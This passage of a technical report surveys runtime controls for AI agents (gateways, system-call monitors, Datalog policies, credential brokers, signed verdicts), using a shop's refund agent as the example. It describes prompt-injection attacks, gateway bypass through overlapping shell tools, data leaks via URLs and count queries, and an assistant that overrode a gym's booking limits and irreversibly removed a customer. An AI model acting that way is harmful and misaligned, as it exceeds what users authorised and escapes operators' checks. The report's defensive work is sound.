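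Neither a hook nor a gateway controls what a tool does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a patch, a proposed code change, is well formed, but then silently deletes a system file containing password hashes. The call looks harmless and the output is what the agent expected. The AgentBouncer system therefore intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It denied the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. A competing monitor classified the same deletion as malicious but only observed events after they occurred, so it killed the process after the file was gone.

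Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks against coding agents. It reduced the share that succeeded from 99.41% with no defence to 10.59%, or 36 attacks. Most of those 36 probably succeeded because of wrong verdicts rather than actions that escaped interception, since reading a file or using the network always requires a system call. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to an average harmless task, which is bearable for a coding agent working in the background, but a customer waiting in a chat window would notice.

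*Kairos* puts the boundary around the whole agent by running it in a small virtual machine. Every file change and network request, whether a tool call or a script caused it, passes through a monitor on the host computer, which adds about two milliseconds to each. The guarantee assumes that the machine has no other channel out. *Kairos* also treats the connection to the model's provider as internal to the agent, so the monitor would presumably miss hosted tools like those OpenAI runs on its own servers, since their effects never cross the boundary.

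Lower placements cover more routes but provide less information about what an action means. A gateway receives the refund as a call with an order number and an amount, but at the network boundary it is an encrypted request to the payment company. Kairos decrypts such requests, but its operator would still need a rule stating that the number 4000 in a certain position means $40.00. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that the precision of confinement in general depends on how well the policy's terms map onto low-level requests. Zou and colleagues compare the problem to that of packet-filtering firewalls, which can't recognize SQL injection. If false information in an agent's memory leads it to write a wrong figure into a file, the resulting system call is an ordinary file write.

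AgentBouncer compensates by supplying the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason with each system call it judges. A shop could instead place checks at two points. A gateway would enforce the $100 limit, and a boundary below it would only have to stop other programs from contacting the payment company, without interpreting amounts.

### What the policy engine may assume

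A decision point can only evaluate the facts it receives. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, are unusually explicit about this dependence. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, in which an edge from one event to another means that the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. This rule stops an agent from leaking data:

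```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside the organization and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Further rules pass the labels along the graph, so an email that depends on a summary of an untrusted document is also tainted.

When the agent attempts an action, FORGE identifies the message that led to it and waits until the policy engine has received every event that could have influenced the action. Without this wait, a fast agent might send an email before the engine received the event showing that the agent had read a secret file. FORGE then collects the facts about the action, the authenticated identity and the history, and evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If at least one rule allows the action and none denies it, the action runs. If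 no rule allows or denies it, a default applies.

FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that the facts faithfully describe what happened. This is an assume-guarantee contract, in which a component guarantees its own behaviour as long as the rest of the system meets stated assumptions. The engineers who install FORGE's hooks have to meet those assumptions by covering every channel through which actions leave and every place where relevant events occur. The hooks run inside the agent's framework, and Palumbo and colleagues treat them as trusted, so Zou and colleagues' objection applies to the hooks too.

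Violating the second condition can do damage even when FORGE intercepts every action. Suppose the support agent reads a supplier's document through an unhooked function. FORGE never records the document as untrusted, and Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the rule above doesn't fire. If the default is to allow, the email goes out with a normal verdict. An error in the other direction, such as an extra edge in the graph, only makes FORGE block actions it should allow.

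How the author writes a rule determines which way a missing fact cuts. Palumbo and colleagues also give this one:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule blocks the call if the record of an approval is lost. So for payments, it is safer to require evidence that an action is acceptable than to look for evidence that it is dangerous. The rule still fails if FORGE doesn't recognize the call as protected, which is a reason to deny calls by default.

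In the developers' own tests, FORGE cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hidden instructions, from 14.1% to 0.9%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where Reddy and colleagues had found that simple checks help, FORGE raised the average success rate of three stronger models from 74.7% to 81.5%.

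Part of the gain in such tasks probably comes from feedback, since FORGE returns the reasons for a denial and the agent can correct its call. OBPE instead returns only an opaque failure, and *Causality Laundering* explains why one might prefer that. If a monitor refuses to let an agent read a salary record and gives the reason, the agent learns that the record exists, and hidden instructions can make it reveal this in a harmless-looking email. Similarly, a fraudster who sees a message that refunds above $100 need approval can ask for an amount that doesn't.

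### The OBPE trials

Millstone and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such middleware's effects. They gave four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products that companies use to track work and support requests. Each of 17 combinations of model and defence ran every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in the prompt and the same agents with OBPE added.

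A trial had a "trace failure" when protected data reached the model, when an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or when a forbidden change went through. All three can be checked from the logs without anyone's judgment. Another model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. The "safe and useful" trials had no trace failure, followed the expected tool path, and, according to the judge model, did the allowed work without revealing protected facts.

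| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

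The rules in the prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but hardly affected what they read or changed, while OBPE stopped nearly all of those reads and changes.

These are raw rates, and some of the tasks are variants of one another. When the authors gave each of the 35 underlying scenarios equal weight, trace failures fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). The rise in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points when a second model judged the results.

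Much of the fall in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, came from enforcing the policy correctly. The right response to 12 of the 71 tasks was to deny or hold them, and the judge counted each of those as unfulfilled. Those 12 tasks account for about 13 of the 18 points, if agents without OBPE fulfilled them at their average rate. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, far too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

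On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs when the rules were in the prompt, and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. Millstone and colleagues also tried a reviewer model that approved or replaced the agent's messages. On Sonnet, 58.6% of those trials had a trace failure, because the reviewer acted after the tools had run.

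The company designed the tasks, the policies and the defence, which is a reason to expect smaller gains elsewhere. The paper discloses that a fault in the simulated products affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding those trials changes the reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

The trials measure how the middleware handles the calls it receives, not whether calls can bypass it. With OBPE switched on, the setup routed every call through it, and the attacker didn't look for another route. The most relevant figure for the shop is the drop in forbidden changes from 5.5% to zero, because most of the trace failures involved reading data.

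In 4 of the 1,065 trials with the full OBPE system, the agent's answer still contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agent had worked out the address from a visible name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address.

### Rules or a judge model

OBPE, FORGE and ARM compute their verdicts from fixed rules, so the same call with the same facts gets the same verdict. Fixed rules work well for enforcing a $100 limit, but not for deciding whether a customer has described a real defect and so qualifies for a shop's refund. Some developers give such questions to a second language model.

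Google offers a preview of middleware that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that a judge model compares each proposed call with rules written in plain language and with what the user asked for. If a call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message. In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company, so the judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. The main attraction is that this requires no rule about drafts, whereas a person writing fixed rules would have had to think of the deletion in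 advance.

However, the verdicts may vary, as Google's own engineer warns in Pogorelec's report. She recommends observing them in a dry run before enforcing them, and using the feature alongside other controls. The judge also relies on the information it is given, so if a policy depends on the date of an earnings release, the agent's instructions have to include that date.

The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which an application receives piece by piece as the model produces them, although Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the feature as evaluating each proposed tool call. Chat products often use streaming. A team that turned it on to make its agent feel faster would apparently disable the check. OBPE's tests also left out streamed responses.

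A judge model can also be fooled by the same tricks as the agent. *Causality Laundering* keeps language models out of ARM's decisions for that reason. *Kairos* accepts the risk but limits it by using fixed rules for most actions and the judge only for those the rules leave open. When the monitor refused all the open cases, the agent completed 42.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. With a judge, it completed about as many as an undefended agent, or over 80%. Adding the judge did not raise attack success beyond the usual variation between runs. Attack success was 2.7%, compared with 47.0% for the undefended agent.

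AgentBouncer also checks fixed rules before consulting its judge. To save time, the judge can extend an "allow" for one file to everything below a parent folder, and the system reuses that verdict for the rest of the run, so a single mistake could cover many files. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies especially here because the original check was a guess.

For refunds, the judge should probably only be able to make the verdict stricter, which can be done by adding its verdict as a third term to OBPE's minimum. Then even a persuasive story can't get a $600 refund past the owner's limit, and the judge's worst possible error is to hold up or refuse a legitimate refund. Kairos gives its judge more power because coding tasks are too varied for rules alone, but a refund desk handles far fewer kinds of action and can manage without a judge that powerful.

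### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a fraudster persuades the support agent to issue three separate $90 refunds on an order. Each refund gets an allow verdict because it is under $100, but the shop would have held a single $270 payment for a human to review. Every call passed through the middleware, but the policy examines one call at a time and doesn't check the total.

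Kaptein and colleagues, some of whom work at Kyvvu, a company in this field, argue that most violations organizations fear are of this kind. Reading a customer database is normal, and so is emailing someone outside the organization, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. They propose that a policy take four inputs: the agent's identity, everything it has done so far in the run, the action it proposes next, and the state of the organization. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its toolkit did not yet relate permitted calls to one another, and listed this capability as planned work.

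For the refunds, the policy layer could keep a running total per order and hold any refund that would take the total above $100. But this only works if it decides one refund at a time. If two $90 refunds for the same order arrive at once and both are checked against a total of zero, both pass. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the policy layer to make such decisions in sequence, using a history that is already complete. Their trials didn't test this type of limit.

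In one measured case from the trials, permitted calls together revealed hidden data. OBPE hid a column of email addresses from the agent but still let it filter by that column and receive the number of matching rows. The agent asked how many addresses contained "@partner" and got two, then asked about "yara" and "singh" and got one each. It had learned parts of the hidden addresses without receiving any of them. Forbidding filters on hidden columns would stop this, but legitimate rules about who may read which rows use the same filters. The paper suggests rounding the counts or limiting the number of queries, but tests neither.

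FORGE's graph catches sequences in which data flows from one call to the next. *Causality Laundering* extends the idea to denials, because an agent can also act on what it learns from a refusal. After ARM denies a call, it links the next call to that denial and blocks the next call too. In the test, ARM refused to let the agent read a password file, then blocked an email stating that the file existed. The paper reports only three scenarios and acknowledges that the rule will block harmless calls that happen to follow a denial. For example, an agent that is denied a $600 refund and then tries to look up the order might be blocked again.

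A monitor sometimes needs the history of more than one agent to detect a violation. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that lets its advisory agent, but not its trading agent, read about pending deals. If the advisory agent delegates a task to the trading agent, it can pass on information about those deals even though each agent stayed within its permissions.

*Kairos* instead delays the decision. In its example, a setup guide from the internet tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the installation alone doesn't show whether the script is malicious. The monitor lets the agent continue on a private copy of the files. When the script later runs and tries to send out a secret key, the monitor blocks that request and the judge discards the script.

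This works well for files because the monitor can discard a copy. A payment is final once the request leaves, so the monitor would have to hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. The agent might then tell the customer that the money is on its way while the shop is still deciding whether to send it.

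## Closing the other routes to the same effect

An agent often has several tools that can do the same job, and a gateway checks only the calls that reach it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents an open-source authorization gateway of the same name, which runs on a different machine from the agent. In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools enabled alongside the gateway. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway did not check it.

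The paper gives no count of these tests, so they don't show how often this happens. It happened without anything breaking, because the model had two tools that suited the task and only one of them led to the gateway. If the shop's support agent has a payment tool behind the gateway and also a shell, it can use the shell to send the payment company a refund request that never reaches the gateway.

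### A condition for having no other route

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state precisely what an operator needs here. Their system, SpecHarness, turns written instructions into requirements that a separate program enforces on an agent. An action a is closed under this condition:

Closed(a) ⟺ ∀ π ∈ AvailPaths : π ~ a ⇒ (Governed(π, a) ∨ Denied(π))

Here π is any path available in the system, and π ~ a means that π can produce an effect equivalent to a's. The condition holds only if every such path either goes through the authorization for a or is closed off.

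Denying the agent a route satisfies the condition just as checking the route does, and this saves work. If the agent can't write to the database, the shop doesn't need a refund policy for database writes. The condition is also more practical than the formula for complete mediation, which is about effects. An operator can examine the routes before any refund goes out, but can find a violation of the formula only afterward.

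Take a $150 refund on order 7713, which the policy holds for a human. The shop has at least five routes to it:

| Route | What happens to the hold | What would close the route |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | The gateway applies it | Nothing more |
| A direct web request to the payment company | The gateway receives no call | No payment credentials and no network access for the agent |
| A database write that marks a refund as failed | The nightly job finds the entry and pays it | No write access for the agent, and a nightly job that uses the gateway |
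| A request to the supervisor's agent | That agent's policy has no hold above $100 | A policy that follows the request from one agent to the next |
| An administrator's script | The script has its own copy of the credentials | A new key that only the gateway has |

The route through the supervisor's agent is easy to overlook because the gateway checks that agent's refund and issues a genuine allow verdict. But the gateway applies the policy for the supervisor's agent, and closing this route requires the authorization that belonged to the original action. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies call this pattern a confused deputy: someone with few privileges gets an agent with more privileges to do what they couldn't do themselves. One remedy would be to extend OBPE's minimum to every agent that handled the request,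 so that the support agent's "hold" still applies after the handover.

Li and colleagues draw a graph of everything the agent can reach, including tools, subprocesses and file stores. The administrator's script wouldn't be in that graph if the agent can neither start nor influence it. A shop that only wants to control its agents can leave the script out, but a shop that wants a verdict for every refund has to add it. The nightly job belongs in the graph either way, because the agent may be able to supply its input even though it can't start the job.

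Closing every route is hard even in a laboratory. On a benchmark of 87 tasks, Li and colleagues derived 250 requirements strict enough to enforce, but only 110 (44%) concerned actions whose routes they had audited and found closed. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the agent act in an isolated workspace and then inspects the result. This works for a badly formatted file, which the agent can correct, but not for a payment. Li and colleagues also exclude undeclared external channels from their guarantee, so an agent can still violate a requirement through a route that nobody put in the graph.

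### Finding the routes

It is better to build the inventory by working backwards from the effect than by starting from the agent's list of tools. That list will include the payment tool and probably the shell, but it will omit the nightly job, which isn't a tool. Refunds are issued through the shop's account at the payment company, so the inventory starts with which keys can issue refunds on that account, who has a copy of each key, and what can make each program with a copy act. For the nightly job, tracing what can make it act leads to the database table it reads, and from there to everything that can write to the table.

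Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that database queries, configuration files and code changes may look like data but can alter what a system does. This is also true of a comment field if it can trigger a bot or a slash command. Suppose the support agent can leave notes on orders, and a colleague wrote a bot that refunds any order with a note beginning "/refund". The agent can then issue refunds through the note tool, though neither the tool's name nor its description mentions money. Santos-Grueiro's system treats a field as harmless only if its connector demonstrates that the receiving system does nothing with the content, and it rejects any field that nobody has classified.

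Someone also has to decide which effects are equivalent, because the formula takes the relation ~ as given. A $150 discount code isn't a refund and doesn't go through the payment company, but a fraudster would accept either. If the shop holds $150 refunds for approval but lets the agent issue $150 codes freely, it hasn't really closed the action. But if it counts everything of value as a refund, managers will have to approve even free shipping.

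The inventory also goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. This would expose an unregistered agent, but probably not a registered one that had gained a new way to write to the refund table.

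### Removing overlapping tools

The most direct response to Kodathala's finding is to switch off the built-in tools. A support agent doesn't need a shell, so the shop loses nothing it needs by removing it. aiAuthZ includes a command-line program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports a failure if they list the gateway alongside overlapping shell, file or web tools. In Kodathala's test on an installation of the OpenClaw runtime, the program passed a locked-down configuration and failed one that still had the overlapping tools. Kodathala recommends running it automatically on every code change, since an update or a hurried developer can switch a tool back on.

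Kodathala also ranks this as the weakest of the three protections that come with the gateway. The program reads configuration files, so it presumably can't recognize that a custom tool called "run report" accepts any database command. It also doesn't help if an attacker controls the agent process, because the attacker can bring new tools.

A coding agent would lose most of its usefulness without a shell, so the operator has to accept a tool with countless possible effects and make sure it can't reach anything that matters. An operating-system monitor such as AgentBouncer is one way to do that, and the next two measures are simpler.

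### Keeping credentials away from the agent

By default, an agent has far more access than it needs. Ableidinger (2026), writing for a company that sells such controls, explains in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent process on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can access, often including the network, the files and any credentials in memory. A developer who tries the support agent on her own machine may therefore give it the production key for the payment company.

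aiAuthZ's credential broker keeps such keys on the gateway. The agent's call refers to the payment key by a placeholder name. The gateway evaluates the call, and only after an allow verdict does it replace the placeholder with the real key and forward the call. If the agent sends the same request from a shell, it has only the placeholder to offer, and the payment company rejects it. The operator doesn't have to know about the shell for this to work. That is probably why Kodathala considers the broker the strongest of the three protections.

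However, an operator has to set aiAuthZ up this way. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's runtime executes the action. The decision point is then on a separate machine, but the enforcement point, the executor and the keys are still on the agent's machine. A runtime that ignores a "deny", or never requests a verdict, can still pay.

The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly give much the same advice on privilege. Their guidance was published on 1 May, according to NCSC-NZ's announcement, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies want operators to limit each agent to the minimum access its task requires, replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and issue credentials for high-impact actions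 only at the moment of use. They also want a central decision point to verify authorization for each request at runtime.

One of their invented scenarios resembles the shop. An organization's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The organization adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses authorization decisions that the agent has cached, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request would have made the cached decisions useless, and separate credentials would have made the billing and refund agents harder to reach. The guidance reports no measurements, so it is evidence of what experienced agencies worry about, but not of how well these safeguards work.

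Moving a key to the gateway still leaves copies in the nightly job, the administrator's script and perhaps an old email. The shop should therefore give the gateway a new key and cancel the old one. Every forgotten program that used the old key will then stop working, which is disruptive but reveals programs that the inventory missed.

Some routes don't need the key. The agent can write to the table of failed refunds over an open database connection, or use a browser where an employee is logged in to the payment company. A short lifetime also doesn't limit what a credential can do before it expires. A key that is valid for one minute and for every order could empty the account, but restricting the key to $40 on order 7713 would prevent that.

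### Restricting outgoing traffic

The other protection in aiAuthZ puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and blocks the agent from accessing the host machine's files. A built-in web tool may still be enabled, but its requests don't reach their destination.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, takes a similar approach with a gate called SoundGate, which has two ways to make the operating system's kernel force network traffic through it. Khan put the gate outside the agent framework because the frameworks' own approval steps let some actions through during a pause. Five of the six frameworks in the study can pause a run before a sensitive action. In all five, when the agent proposed two actions in the same step, the pause stopped only the one that needed approval, and the other went ahead while the human was still deciding. Live models on unmodified frameworks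 triggered this in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap did no harm.

A network restriction has the advantage of exposing mistakes, as a deny-by-default policy does. If a developer forgets to send a new tool through the gateway, the tool fails with a connection error the first time anyone tries it.

A network restriction controls only network traffic. Khan excludes a malicious tool's use of shared files, shared memory and communication between programs on the same machine, which need a separate operating-system policy. In the shop, the refund table might be a file in a folder that the agent shares with the nightly job. The agent could add an entry without any network traffic, and the job, which runs outside the restricted network, would pay the refund. The restriction also doesn't cover hosted tools, which run on the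 model provider's servers, and Kairos presumably doesn't either.

An agent can also leak data through the gateway itself. If the gateway allows it to fetch web pages, the agent can put a customer's address into the URL it requests, where the site's owner can read it. aiAuthZ's default policy therefore starts with an empty list of permitted sites.

### Having the resource refuse other callers

Every route to a refund ends at the payment company, and every route to the refund table ends at the database. If the resource accepts requests only from the executor, the number of routes to it no longer matters. The shop could give the executor the only database account that can write to the refund table, and ask the payment company to accept refund requests only from a client with a particular certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS, in which each side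 proves its identity with a certificate, for calls between agents and services. Restricting access at the resource also stops the administrator's script, which restrictions on the agent's network would not.

An incident from August suggests why the resource is a good place to enforce a rule. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than customers were allowed to. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved this way of getting one. A booking system that refused early reservations, and let only staff or the listed customer remove a name from the waiting list, would have stopped both changes whatever tool the assistant used.

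The shop can't always have this, because the payment company decides which keys to offer and may offer only one, with full access. The shop's best option is then to put its own small service in front of the payment company and make sure nothing else has the key, which brings back the problem of copies.

More seriously, the certificate proves only that a request came from the executor. If the executor accepts requests from anything on the internal network, the agent can skip the gateway and send a refund request straight to the executor. The payment company then sees a valid certificate and pays. So the executor has to verify that each request it receives comes with an allow verdict for that exact refund.

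### aiAuthZ on the calls it received

The policy in aiAuthZ depends on who is asking. Each user's software uses that user's secret key to compute an authentication code over the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway rejects messages with a wrong code, a repeated nonce or a time more than five minutes off. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway gives the call only the rights of that message's sender. It then checks that the sender's role may use the tool, that the arguments are within limits, and that there haven't been too many calls. The text of a message doesn't affect the sender's rights, even if it claims that the owner has approved something.

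Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single dangerous tool call in the five runs counted as a failure to refuse. Fable 5 refused all eight. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Qwen3 Max faced only four scenarios because its provider limited the number of requests, and it refused one. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models.

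That last result is less impressive than it sounds, as the paper acknowledges, because the scenarios needed owner-only tools, the caller wasn't an owner, and the policy denied those tools to everyone else. The test does show that the outcome no longer depended on the model, so a company that switched to a cheaper one wouldn't have to worry about its refusal rate for these attacks.

A nine-case comparison in the same study is more informative about the design. The policy blocked all nine cases with the identity check, while a version with only argument rules blocked four, because it couldn't distinguish the owner running a harmless-looking command from a stranger running the same one. Kodathala wrote both versions, the second in the style of a rival system, so the comparison measures the value of the identity check, not the quality of the rival.

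The identity check doesn't help when the attack arrives under the right person's name. If the owner asks the agent to summarize a document with hidden instructions, the agent follows them with the owner's rights, and only the argument rules and rate limits can still stop it. AgentDojo's banking tasks test this case. In these tests, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the two tested models made on the attacker's behalf, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment, the first to a new payee, which lowered the completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 80% for both models. AgentDojo had recorded no successful attack on either model even without a defence, so on these tasks the shop would have gained little protection in exchange for the lower completion rate. A list of known payees would suit refunds better,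 since they go back to the account that paid.

All these results hold only for calls routed through the gateway. The gateway stopped every attack in the main test, where the models had no second set of tools. In the test with the two runtimes, the models did have a second set, and the gateway stopped none of the sensitive actions. The software was the same in both tests, and the difference was in the configuration around it. Kodathala, who built aiAuthZ, is the paper's only author, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

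### One gateway as target and bottleneck

A gateway that holds every credential is an obvious target. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers because they collect secrets such as API keys in one place. Kodathala concedes that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design.

Moving all the keys into one gateway can lower the average number stolen but raise the chance of losing them all at once, so whether it is worse than leaving them where they were depends on which the shop fears more. As an invented example, suppose five programs have one key each, and an intruder gets into each program with a probability of 2% a year, independently. The shop then loses 0.1 keys a year on average, and the chance of losing all five in the same year is about three in a billion. If a well-guarded gateway has all five keys and a 1% chance of a break-in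 each year, the average loss falls to 0.05 keys, but the chance of losing all five rises to 1%. Real break-ins are rarely independent. If each of the five programs has copies of all five keys, which seems common enough in small companies, the gateway lowers both the average loss and the chance of losing all five.

The shop can keep most of the benefit by using more than one gateway. One could hold only the payment key and handle only refunds, while another handles email and documents. The shop might also limit the payment key to refunds, with a daily maximum that the payment company enforces. An intruder who takes over the payment gateway could then issue refunds up to that maximum each day, but couldn't read the shop's correspondence or transfer its balance abroad.

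The gateway is also a single point of failure. If it is available 99.9% of the time, all the agents that depend on it are unable to act at the same time for about 43 minutes a month. Running several copies helps, but the copies must share their record of used nonces. Otherwise someone can submit the same message to two of them, and both will accept it. The shared record can also fail. Speed is less of a concern. SoundGate admitted about 12,000 actions a second on one machine while saving its state to disk, and added about a millisecond to each write. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision, though that presumably excludes the time needed to reach another machine over the network.

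After the first long outage, someone will be tempted to keep a spare key for emergencies. That key would be a sixth route to the $150 refund, and a tired engineer may well leave it in a script. If the shop needs a spare key, it should store it where no agent can read it, alert a second person whenever anyone uses it, and replace it after each use.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision point and warn against relying on a single security mechanism. An organization can follow both recommendations by having one component make the decision and several enforce it. A mistake in the credential broker then need not lead to a payment, because the network restriction is still in place. But this is a lot of infrastructure for a small shop, and the agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this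 advice literally would have the agent draft each refund and an employee send it from a system the agent can't reach. Refunds would be slower than if they were automatic, and employees would have to read the drafts carefully.

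## Signed verdicts that the executor checks before acting

Every refund at the shop ends with an executor sending a payment instruction, whatever route the request took. If the executor pays any well-formed request, skipping the policy stage leads to an unchecked payment. The shop can have the executor refuse every request without a valid allow verdict for exactly that refund, so that skipping the policy stage leads to a refusal instead. The forgotten nightly job then fails on its first night and keeps failing until somebody connects it to the decision point.

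The executor also no longer has to rely on where a request came from. An agent on the internal network can still skip the gateway and contact the executor directly, but the executor won't issue a refund without a verdict.

### A verdict for the $40 refund

Suppose the decision point allows the $40 refund on order 7713. Its signed verdict could have these fields:

| Field | Value for this refund | What could go wrong without it |
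|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Hash of the canonical action: refund, order 7713, 40.00 US dollars, original account | The verdict would cover other refunds |
| Decision | Allow | The executor might pay on a signed "deny" |
| Caller | The support agent | Another agent could use the verdict |
| Intended executor | The shop's refund service | A second executor could accept the same verdict |
| Policy version | 12 | The verdict would survive a change to the rules |
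| Validity | 14:02 to 14:07 today | Someone could use the verdict next month |
| Nonce | A random value | The executor might pay twice |
| Key identifier | The decision point's current key | The executor wouldn't know which public key to use |
| Signature | Computed over all the fields above | Anyone could write a verdict |

The verdict needs a decision field because some systems sign denials as well as approvals, so that they can later show what they refused. An executor that checked only the signature would make a payment even when the signed verdict was a denial.

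*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for payments by people, organizations and agents. Its hash covers more of the payment, including the payer, source account, payee, currency, payment network and fees. If the hash left out fees, a program could add a $30 handling fee to the $40 refund and the verdict would still match.

A verdict of this kind covers one exact refund, so the agent can't use it for a smaller one. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, gives the example of a policy that permits refunds of up to 60 units and a verdict that approves a refund of 40. If the agent then asks for 30, it needs a new verdict, even though the policy permits that amount. A verdict for "up to 40" would need further rules about how many refunds may use it and what they may total.

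### How the executor checks it

The executor's part fits in a short function:

```
def execute(request, verdict):
    payment = freeze(build_payment(request))
    if not signed_by_trusted_key(verdict):
        refuse()
    if verdict.decision != ALLOW:
        refuse()
    if verdict.executor != MY_NAME:
        refuse()
    if verdict.caller != authenticated_caller(request):
        refuse()
    if verdict.action_hash != sha256(canonical(payment)):
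        refuse()
    with database.write_transaction():
        if verdict.policy_version != current_policy_version():
            refuse()
        if not verdict.start <= now() <= verdict.end:
            refuse()
        if not mark_used(verdict.nonce):
            refuse()
        save(payment, verdict)
    send(payment)
```

Here `refuse` raises an error, so nothing after it runs, and the database discards any changes from the unfinished transaction.

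The executor first builds the instruction it will send to the payment company, then computes the hash from that instruction. It must not accept a hash that comes with the request, because a program that changed the amount could have left the old hash in place. Wang's system also recomputes the hash from the final bytes just before sending. The `freeze` step stands for whatever prevents other code from changing the instruction between the check and the sending.

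The key identifier only selects a key from the executor's own list. If the executor accepted a public key enclosed in the verdict, an attacker could generate a key pair, sign with the private key and enclose the public one. ZeroGate also signs a fixed label along with the hash, so nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as an approval.

The last checks happen inside one database transaction. If two copies of the executor received the same verdict at the same moment, and each found the nonce unused before either marked it, both would pay. `mark_used` therefore has to check and mark the nonce in one indivisible step. When Wang started eight processes that all presented the same pass to one database, one succeeded and seven failed.

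The executor should also read the clock inside the transaction. An earlier version of ZeroGate read the time before it waited for the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. A test exposed the error, and Wang fixed it and repeated the cloud and fault experiments. Few reviewers would have spotted the error, because the code did check the expiry time.

With this function in place, the earlier mix-up between dollars and cents no longer costs the shop $4,000. The decision point allowed $40.00, but the executor reads 4,000 as dollars and builds an instruction for $4,000. The hash of that instruction differs from the one in the verdict, so the executor refuses. If someone resubmits the verdict after the $40 refund has gone out, the executor finds the nonce in its database and refuses. If the verdict first arrives at 14:08, the executor refuses because the verdict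 had expired at 14:07.

The hash comparison wouldn't catch the error if the executor's own code used the wrong units when instructing the payment company. The executor would describe its instruction as a $40 refund, get a matching hash and send $4,000.

A matching hash is also far from enough by itself. Wang ran several versions of the check on 1,360 test inputs that should have failed. The full check rejected all of them. A version that only compared the actions accepted 1,200, because most of the inputs had the right action but failed on something else, such as an old policy version or a used nonce. A version with everything except the action comparison accepted 140. The inputs are variations on 68 scenarios, and Wang wrote the scenarios, the expected answers and the checks. The results show that each check catches something, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

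### One encoding for equal actions

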